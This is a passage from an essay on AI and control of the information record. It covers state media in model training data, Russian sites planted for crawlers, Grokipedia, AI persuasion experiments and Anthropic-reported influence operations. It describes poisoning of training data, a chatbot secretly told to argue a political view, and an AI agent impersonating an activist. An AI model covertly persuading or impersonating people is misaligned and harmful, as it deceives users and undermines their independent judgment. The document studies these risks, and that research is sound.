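In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this influence in six linked studies. Two of the researchers, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, had already studied Chinese censorship. The team collected about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had either scripted for newspapers to print or chosen for Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

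The researchers first looked for this text in CulturaX, a free collection of web pages that developers can use as training data. Their software compared five-word sequences and counted a page as a match if the overlap was large enough that human readers generally suspected copying. Of 189 million Chinese-language pages, 3.1 million (1.64 per cent) matched. Pages about football or the weather matched at about that rate, but the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent among pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions.

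The matching pages outnumbered pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this exaggerates the difference because other websites copy Wikipedia too. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

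AI companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised text from Chinese state media. They took 1,000 phrases typical of state media, each 20 words long, and gave the first half of each to five OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as high a share as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Their training data therefore very probably included state media.

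To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers used Llama 2, a small model from Meta whose training data included very little Chinese. They trained one copy further on scripted news, a second on unscripted state-controlled news about the same topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it replied that China was a democratic country.

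This may be harder than the figure of 6,400 articles suggests. The articles came last in the model's training, and later training tends to influence a model more than earlier training. They might have much less effect if a developer mixed them into trillions of words from other sources.

If state media affects commercial models too, their answers should be most favourable to the state in the language of that media. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers to hide the original language. Nine research assistants judged the answer originally given in Chinese to be more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance. The difference was greater in larger models, and it also appeared with questions that real people had asked about Xi or the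 Communist Party.

The last study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the people who speak its language. Where the press had little freedom, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or slightly more critical in the local language.

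Only the Llama 2 experiment shows that state media caused a change, because it was the only study in which the researchers controlled what the model was trained on. The tests in two languages show that asking in Chinese produces a more favourable answer, but they can't show why, since people writing in Chinese might praise China more even if no official told them to. The comparison of countries is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including wealth. Waight and colleagues accepted that none of the six studies was decisive, but argued that state control of the media best explained the results taken together. Their case is strong for China, where they looked for evidence at each step from the newspaper to the chatbot, and more tentative for the other countries.

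The models tested in the paper were out of date by the time it appeared, and Messing, a co-author, repeated the main tests on newer ones. Across 38 countries, the less press freedom a country had, the more flattering the models' answers about its government tended to be in the local language. The correlation was very strong (−0.89, where −1 is perfect), but it does not measure how flattering the answers were. The newer models had also memorised much more of the state media's phrasing.

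Of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Training data may not fully explain this, since the company has to follow Chinese rules. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was more biased about Taiwan in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what one would expect if the bias came from Chinese training data. The company may have tuned its English answers for foreign readers, though the paper calls this explanation speculative.

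Yang's earlier work on the "authoritarian data problem" found that censorship can leave a ruler's own software with poor data on what people think. But the ruler benefits when chatbots abroad are trained on the censored text, because criticism is missing from it. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, reported no evidence that governments had done this on purpose in the past, but predicted that they would try. State outlets also have an advantage over independent newspapers in getting into training data, because they usually publish for free, while newspapers put articles behind paywalls or sue AI companies to keep their work out. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles.

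Brandon Stewart said in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger". A reader who sees an article in the *People's Daily* knows that the Chinese Communist Party publishes it, but a chatbot trained on the article may repeat its claims without naming the newspaper.

### Writing for the crawlers

Russian propagandists have tried to influence chatbots. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently meant less for human readers than for the crawlers that collect web pages for search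 engines and AI developers. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

A planted article can affect a chatbot in two ways. A developer may include it in the training data for a future model, which can take months. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so the article can reach a user on the day it appears.

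Studies of how well this works have produced very different results. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and reported that the chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33 per cent of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* questioned that result. It tested four chatbots and found that only 5 per cent of 416 answers supported a false claim. It also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for relying on obscure ones.

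Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, used software to write 6,000 questions about Ukraine, some based on Kremlin propaganda and others on ordinary news, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10 per cent of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with the Kremlin's version, and the share was lower for questions based on ordinary news. This is the best evidence about what a typical user is likely to see.

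GDI chose questions about data voids, subjects that reliable news outlets have barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated a false or disputed claim in about 70 per cent of their answers. One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim found only on Russian state-aligned sites. Mistral said yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and said it had found no independent confirmation, but GDI counted this as repeating the claim too. Mistral presented such a claim as true in about a third of all its answers, and Claude in about a fifth. When GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, some answers stated the capture as a fact and others said there was no evidence for it.

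Few people will ask about Volnoye, so the low figures better reflect the harm so far. But a controller that wants to falsify the record of a particular event needs to influence only the answers about that event, and it may be able to create the data void itself. If a government keeps reporters out of a province and closes the local newspaper, its own account may be the only one a chatbot can find.

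The secret network also seems to matter much less than openly state-run media. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by a hostile state in 34.6 per cent of answers in Russian, 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. Only 1 per cent of these citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to official Russian media and institutions. The share of answers with these citations did not rise before the election, so the researchers attributed it mainly to how the assistants choose sources. The answers were generally accurate but rarely identified a source as state-owned.

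Some developers now filter out known propaganda sites. *TildeOpen LLM*, a 2026 paper about a language model, reports that the model's developers excluded every domain under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the training data. GDI tested a similar filter on Claude's web searches. Blocking 191 sites almost completely removed them from the results, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 against 13 out of 34). Although the sample was small, the result is what one would expect if other websites had already copied the claims, as they had with most of the Chinese state text in CulturaX.

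### An encyclopaedia with one owner

The owner of an AI company can choose its models' training data, and so doesn't need to plant anything in it. In June 2025 Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would use its Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then train a new model on the result. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, compared the plan to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He argued that models from different companies tend to express similar views because they are trained on much the same text, and that Musk wanted to change the text because he had failed to change the views Grok expressed in other ways.

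Marcus doubted the plan would work because there was too much text to rewrite by hand, automatic rewriting might not produce the views Musk wanted, and a model trained on altered text might perform worse. The first two obstacles look smaller now, since developers routinely use models to rewrite training text more clearly. An owner could try to change the opinions in the text at the same time.

On 27 October 2025, Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia of about 885,000 articles written by its AI model, Grok. Musk wanted an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considered biased towards the left. Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. On Wikipedia, volunteers debate changes in public, and anyone can read every earlier version of an article.

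Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* (2025). Much of Grokipedia closely followed Wikipedia, but articles about elected officials and controversial subjects differed more than the rest. Grok tended to rewrite Wikipedia's best articles, especially biographies and those on politics, society and history. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, and it cited the conspiracy site Infowars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront dozens of times. Taha Yasseri and Saeedeh Mohammadi compared more than 17,000 pairs of articles and found that, where the two encyclopaedias differed sharply, Grokipedia cited news sources further to the right, most often in articles on politics, history and religion.

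These audits measured similarity and sources, and did not check every claim. A shift to the right also doesn't prove that an article is false, particularly to readers who think Wikipedia leans left. For control of the record, the more important difference from Wikipedia is that one company can revise every Grokipedia article at once. Grokipedia also reaches people who don't visit it. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited it in answers to several questions, mostly on obscure subjects.

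### Removing and forging documents

Governments can still change the record without AI, by removing documents. From 31 January 2025, US agencies took down web pages to comply with President Trump's orders on gender and diversity. *The New York Times* counted more than 8,000 pages removed within days. In February a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore pages that doctors had been using. New administrations often rewrite government websites, and supporters of the removals saw many of the pages as statements of the previous administration's policy. But some held health data and historical material.

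Searching for forbidden material by keyword produces obvious mistakes. In March 2025 the Associated Press obtained a list of more than 26,000 images that the US military had marked for deletion. They included pictures of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, apparently because of the word "gay". A language model would probably not make this mistake, and it could also find pages that a keyword search would miss. The purge would be more thorough, and critics would have fewer absurd examples to cite.

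AI also makes documents easier to forge. Orwell's clerk thought a few lines of print and a couple of faked photographs would be enough to bring his invented war hero, Comrade Ogilvy, into existence. A model could now generate Ogilvy's school reports, letters home and a video of his grieving mother. In Index on Censorship's *History is being written by the AI victors* (2025), the Indian historian Romila Thapar said she expected "massive forging of many documents" to support false versions of history. Peter Frankopan, a historian at Oxford, replied that forgery was as old as writing and that historians could learn the skills to deal with it. This may be true of historians, who compare documents for a living, but most people will see the video and never learn what a historian thought of it.

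The historian Thum Ping Tjin gave a different reason not to exaggerate AI's role. He said South-East Asian governments had long been able to invent and censor history and enforce their own version. Officials in Singapore questioned him for hours after he criticised the official account of the country's separation from Malaysia.

### False records and real memories

People may still remember what happened after the documents have changed, but psychologists have known since before modern AI that altered pictures can affect such memories. In *Changing history* (2007), Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Elizabeth Loftus showed 299 people real or doctored photographs of public events. They added crowds of onlookers to the famous picture of a man facing a line of tanks near Tiananmen Square, and people who saw the doctored version remembered more people at the event. They also added masked demonstrators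 and riot police to a photograph of a peaceful protest in Rome against the Iraq war. People who saw that version remembered the protest as more violent and were less willing to join protests in future.

A team led by MIT Media Lab researchers has repeated this kind of experiment with AI. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), 200 people looked at a set of pictures and later saw the same pictures or AI-altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from altered pictures reported about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again, and were more confident in those false memories.

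A chatbot can create false memories without pictures. In a 2024 experiment on witness interviews, 200 people watched a silent video of a robbery. Some then answered questions from a chatbot built on a language model, a few of them misleading. One referred to the robbers' car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. When people accepted the false detail, the chatbot confirmed it and elaborated on it. The chatbot misled people in 36 per cent of their answers to the misleading questions, about three times the rate of false memories in a group that had no such interview, and 1.7 times the rate among people who answered the same questions in a written survey. The false memories were just as common a week later.

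The experiments all concerned details of something people had seen only briefly or knew from the news. They do not show that a chatbot could make people forget a war they had lived through. Participants also could not compare their memories with anyone else's. Outside a laboratory, friends can correct one another, unless they are too afraid to, as people were in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

### Copies in other hands

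All these methods fail against someone who has an earlier copy and can show it to others. Many of the American web pages that vanished in 2025 survive in the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves web pages. Many are also in a collection that libraries and volunteers have made at the end of every presidential term since 2008. Harvard's law library copied more than 311,000 datasets from the government's main data site. In August 2025, parts of Article I disappeared from the Library of Congress's online edition of the Constitution. Internet users soon noticed and compared the page with archived versions. The Library blamed a coding error and restored the text.

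AI has created new kinds of copies of the public record. The CulturaX dataset preserves the text of web pages that governments may since have deleted. Anyone who downloaded a language model in 2024 still has it, and the model's owner cannot remotely change what it learned. Such a model is an unreliable source because it can invent details, but anyone trying to control the record would find it hard to collect every copy.

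A government that blocks foreign websites can also block foreign archives, which makes copies kept abroad of little use to people there. Where forgeries are common, it can also call a genuine copy a fake, unless the archive can prove that nobody has altered it. Much of the record of the web's past depends on a single institution, the Internet Archive, which hackers forced offline for several days in October 2024.

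## How far can AI propaganda change what people believe?

Propaganda persuades few people who know that its source would praise the government whatever happened. If the harvest is reported as excellent every year, people can't learn from the reports whether it was. AI lets a controller produce far more propaganda and argue more skilfully, but the propaganda still persuades people only if they pay attention to it and find it somewhat credible.

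### Why listeners discount propaganda

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far someone can persuade a rational listener who knows they are trying to. Their example was a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant before a judge decides the case, but their numbers can also describe a government and its citizens. Suppose citizens think there is a 30 per cent chance that the regime is good, and will support it if they come to think the chance is at least 50 per cent. The government controls the media, and citizens know how often the media lie.

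If the media always report that the regime is good, the report tells citizens nothing. They still think the chance is 30 per cent, and nobody supports the regime. If the media always tell the truth, citizens support it 30 per cent of the time. The government does best by mixing truth and lies. Its media report "good" whenever the regime is good, and also in 3 of 7 cases when it is bad. The probability of a "good" report is then:

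0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

The media report "good" 60 per cent of the time, but those reports are true only half the time (30 per cent out of 60). A citizen who hears "good" therefore thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the report is true, which is just enough for them to support the regime. As a result, citizens support the regime 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as they would if they knew the truth, even though they know the media are slanted.

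The government can't do better than this, because citizens' beliefs after the reports must average out to what they believed before (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). If citizens start out thinking the regime has a probability p of being good, and must reach q before they support it, the most support it can get is p/q. If p is 10 per cent and q is still 50 per cent, the limit is 20 per cent, however well the propaganda is written.

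Even 60 per cent requires the media to admit that the regime is bad in 4 of 7 bad cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow assumed that the sender can't hide or distort a result once it is known. A government that owns the newspapers can do both, and it will be tempted to print "good" every time. If citizens expect this, they ignore the reports and the government's support falls to zero. A ruler might therefore gain by letting editors print some bad news, but a totalitarian ruler is unlikely to allow it.

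A totalitarian ruler also has more reason than most to slant the news. *Government control of the media* (Gehlbach and Sonin, 2014) presents a model of state media in which bias is greater when the government wants to mobilise people for a political goal that may not be in their own interest.

### Hiding who controls the source

A controller can exceed the limit if listeners don't know it controls the source. If everyone believes an outlet is honest, the outlet can report "good" every time and everyone will support the regime.

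Listeners don't even have to be sure. Let h be the probability they give to the outlet being honest, and suppose that a dishonest outlet always reports "good". After a "good" report, they think the chance that the regime is good is:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − h))

This is at least 50 per cent as long as h is at least 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

However, citizens will soon suspect an outlet that only praises the government. Suppose they begin 90 per cent sure that it is honest, and it reports on a series of policies, each with a 30 per cent chance of being good. An honest outlet would praise two in a row only 9 per cent of the time. After two favourable reports, citizens think the chance that the outlet is honest is about 45 per cent, and its praise for a third policy no longer persuades them to support it. A hidden controller therefore has to publish some real criticism, as the Omegas did in Tegmark's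 story when their channels exposed scandals.

*Identity-Based Elections* (Herrera and Sethi, 2022) models citizens who choose some of their news to protect their political loyalties. In the model, official propaganda helps the government only if citizens do not know it is biased or the government censors other media. Otherwise it backfires, and with enough bias the opposition can win even when the government is the better choice.

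The people in these models reason perfectly and receive simple reports. Real propaganda also contains arguments, which may persuade people who distrust the source, and real people sometimes misjudge arguments.

### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

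The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

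| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the human groups.

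The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limit. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

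A propagandist could therefore gain more by adding claims than by checking them. The same experiments suggest that a government would no longer need to find, train and trust thousands of talented speakers to argue with citizens one at a time.

AI also persuaded people to give away money. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

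When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. To keep opinions changed, a propagandist would probably have to repeat the conversations, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

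Other work supports the basic result. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But in all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

A company or government could instead take a chatbot that people already use and secretly instruct it to argue for a particular view. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

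For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the quiet argument would shift support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but the 0.034 effect on the broader measure of opinion was just large enough to be statistically significant.

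The effect was small partly because the chatbot had few chances to argue. Velez and colleagues had chosen a subject, basic income, that is close to everyday talk about jobs and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 per cent of the group never saw the message.

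The arguments were also weak when they appeared. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in a quiet conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. Even after allowing for people who never saw the message, quiet conversations had about a fifth of the effect of open ones. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income did not change their minds more, and weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up.

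Some users noticed the quiet arguments. Users who got them rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and slightly more intent on persuading them, and were a little less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and used it about as often as the other users did.

A controller who wants to stay hidden therefore has to choose between a restrained chatbot, which changes few minds, and a forceful one, which leaves evidence in its answers. Outsiders can look for that evidence by asking the same questions every month and comparing the replies. Slanting many subjects slightly might have a larger total effect, but it would also give outsiders more subjects to check.

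A determined company might change opinions more than the researchers did. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. But many Americans have no firm opinion on basic income, and opinions on abortion or a well-known candidate would probably be harder to change.

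Slanted answers could matter most when users ask a chatbot about politics, since it doesn't have to bring up the subject itself. Few users ask, though. In the last week of September 2026, as the US midterm elections approached, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. People who do ask are also likely to be interested in politics already, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

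The chatbot persuaded people in the open conversation even though they could tell it was trying to. So a controller may gain little by hiding the attempt to persuade, compared with hiding who is behind it.

Telling people that AI wrote a message may not protect them either. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) described an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels made no difference, although most participants believed the labels. The labels identified the writer as AI or a human expert, but did not disclose whose interests the message served. Knowing about bias may matter more, since Velez and colleagues cited research in which chatbots became less persuasive when people thought the chatbots were politically biased.

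### Crowds of people who do not exist

Fake social media accounts let a controller argue publicly without revealing their identity. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warned about groups of AI-run accounts, which they called swarms. Each account keeps its own identity and memory. The accounts work towards a common goal on several platforms, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision.

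Older networks of fake accounts often posted the same text at the same time, so platforms could find them by their similar behavior. An AI model can give every account its own style and posting schedule. It can also introduce the same claim into communities with opposing politics, worded to suit each one, so that people on both sides seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

Schroeder and colleagues argued that people often judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it. This is reasonable if the others made up their own minds. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if one operator runs 101 accounts that appear to be different people, the majority gives whatever answer the operator wants.

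Fake supporters could also help a government without changing anyone's opinion. In Kuran's theory, people hide their opposition when they think few others share it, so large numbers of fake supporters could keep real opponents quiet.

Schroeder and colleagues presented these harms as possibilities, and past evidence is mixed at best. In 2016, staff at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran fake Twitter accounts to try to influence Americans. Just 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its posts, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues thought AI could make such operations cheaper and faster, but more posts will not help much if the same small group sees them.

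Anthropic found nine influence operations among its customers, and most of their content attracted little or no genuine engagement. It traced one to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. That operation used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them. The operation sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic found no sign that the material had spread beyond the operation's own network.

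A platform linked to a company in Istanbul ran about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. It used census and electoral data to target divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 constituencies. Anthropic again found no evidence that the campaign had reached real communities. In Kenya, an operator ordered tweets in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look spontaneous. The tweets reached almost nobody beyond fake accounts and local influencers.

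The operations that reached the most real people used broadcasters that already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French material for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcast it every day on FM. The operator also had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and score the staff's articles to help decide whom to dismiss.

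These nine cases may make AI propaganda look less effective than it is. Anthropic stopped some of the operations before they could build an audience, had limited information about what happened after publication, and could not count operations it failed to detect. Still, the cases show that producing thousands of articles is much easier than getting people to read them.

In an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, an AI agent impersonated a real activist. It read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. Anthropic did not report whether the imitation changed anyone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only conversations between strangers, but noted that messages between people who know each other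 can be unusually effective. A state that already collects private messages would have the material to imitate almost anyone's friends.

### Where no rival source exists

The British and American participants in these experiments could look up a claim afterwards or hear someone argue against it. If a regime has closed every rival source, its propaganda might be more persuasive because nobody rebuts it, or less persuasive because everyone knows who owns the media.

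The most useful evidence comes from an experiment that began in 2015 with 1,800 university students in Beijing, reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018). The researchers gave some of the students 18 months of free access to tools for getting round the Great Firewall and tracked which foreign websites they visited. Nearly half never used the tools, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites.

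For four months, the researchers also encouraged some students to read foreign news, partly by paying them a few dollars for correct answers about current events. Many kept reading after the payments stopped. *Breaching the Great Firewall* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that during the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution in 2016, these students spent an average of 9 minutes on the *New York Times* website, compared with about 2 minutes for students who had only the free tools. At the end of the experiment, about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang concluded that the students had avoided foreign news mainly because they underestimated its value, and probably not out of fear.

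The students who read foreign news learned about events that Chinese media had censored. They became more pessimistic about the economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan to study abroad, though no more likely to plan to protest. When the researchers ranked all the students on these measures together, the median student in this group moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

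This suggests that control of the media had been shaping the students' opinions, even though they had some idea that it was censored. They did not allow for the missing news as much as a perfectly rational listener would have. The change was still moderate. The students also attended elite universities, so it is hard to say how other people would have reacted. The experiment measured the effect of gaining a rival source. It did not test whether a state with no rival sources could use AI to make its propaganda more convincing.

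News spread only slowly from one student to another. If a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used a simple model to estimate what would happen if many more students had access. Without encouragement, most would still not look for foreign news, and censorship would survive. If every student received both access and encouragement, enough would read and pass on the news to inform the whole student population. A government can therefore tolerate gaps in its firewall as long as few people are curious about foreign news. A state chatbot that answers most questions well might help keep that curiosity low.

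A controller without rivals would also have less need to hide. It could require everyone to have the kind of long, open conversation that moved American opinion by 21 points, and repeat it whenever the effect wore off. But participants in the American and British experiments could disagree without risk. If people think a chatbot reports their answers to the police, they have good reason to say it has convinced them, and the government will have trouble finding out whether it has.

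## What do surveillance and managed answers do to independent thought?

People who tell a chatbot what the police want to hear may still privately disagree, but surveillance can also keep people from forming dissenting opinions in the first place. Few people form their opinions alone. They read, try out a half-formed idea on a friend, find that the friend has had the same doubts, and change their minds. If software records all of this, cautious people may avoid both the reading and the conversation.

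### What privacy protects besides secrets

The legal scholar Neil Richards calls the freedom to read, think and talk with others unwatched "intellectual privacy" and, as Jonathon Penney explained in *Chilling Effects* (2016), considers it essential to democracy. A woman who opens an extremist's manifesto may want to find its mistakes, but a log records only that she opened it. If she expects an official to judge her by the log, she is safest reading only what everyone already approves of, and she will know little about the arguments against it.

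Surveillance also makes it harder to find allies. The philosopher Hannah Arendt, who fled Nazi Germany, argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that terror isolates people, and that isolated people have no power, whatever they think. Older tyrannies mostly left private life alone, but totalitarian rule, in her account, destroys it too. It leaves people so lonely that they stop trusting their own experience, because they need other people to confirm it. Winston Smith is in this position when he hears the news about the chocolate ration.

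In a 1967 essay, "Truth and Politics", Arendt explained why facts are especially vulnerable to a government that lies. If every copy of Euclid's geometry disappeared, somebody could work it out again, but nobody can work out who invaded Belgium in 1914 by reasoning alone, because such facts survive only in records and in the memories of witnesses. Arendt expected constant lying to make people stop believing anything, rather than make them believe the lies.

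AI could also take away the privacy of small acts. In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier imagine systems that notice every case of littering or jaywalking, add it to the person's official record and fine them at once. They argue that such enforcement would hold back social progress as well as personal freedom. Some social changes did begin with people who broke the law in private. Gay men in England met in secret for decades before Parliament legalised sex between men in 1967. If the police had detected every offence, far fewer men would have taken the risk, and other people would have had less reason to reconsider the law. This argument is about future systems, and nobody has measured the effect.

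Critics of AI often confuse three reasons why a population might start to sound alike. Frightened people may hide opinions they still hold, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Others may have been persuaded to change their opinions. People who use the same tools may also come to write and think alike without being threatened or argued with. A secret ballot would reveal hidden disagreement only in the first case, which is also the only one that requires someone with the power to punish. Advertisers persuade people without that power, and a company that only wants to sell a good writing assistant might accidentally make millions of people's opinions more alike.

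### Reading and searching after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies. The surveillance had been going on for years, so researchers could study how people's behaviour changed once they knew about it. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people avoid something lawful because they fear it will look suspicious.

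Penney counted visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects from a US government list of terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "jihad". Visits averaged about 2.8 million a month between January 2012 and the leaks, and 2.2 million from then until August 2014. To separate a sudden drop from a gradual decline, he fitted one straight line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after. Excluding the article on Hamas, visits dropped at once by just under 25 per cent. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the leaks, and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards. Visits to Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by about 15 per cent in June 2013, so fear could account for roughly 10 percentage points of the immediate drop. Penney found no clear change in visits to articles about security agencies, which he used for comparison.

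He excluded the Hamas article because two wars in Gaza had caused enormous jumps in its readership. In July 2014, a year after the leaks, it had 1.2 million visits, more than during the war of November 2012. Many people were evidently not too afraid to read about Hamas when it was in the news.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's analysis in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the US Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine it. In the *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because an article's busiest month often depends on the news. An article could peak in 2012 and still lose readers in June 2013 because they feared surveillance.

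Salzberg's other objections are stronger. Penney's method assumed that any change came in June 2013 instead of estimating the date from the data. Total visits to the articles, excluding the one on Hamas, had peaked in April. Salzberg also found no long-term decline in figures from 2015 to 2018. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) noted that Penney had counted only visits from desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. This shift could explain a gradual decline better than a sudden drop. Penney's figures are therefore reasonable evidence of a brief chill but poor evidence that it lasted.

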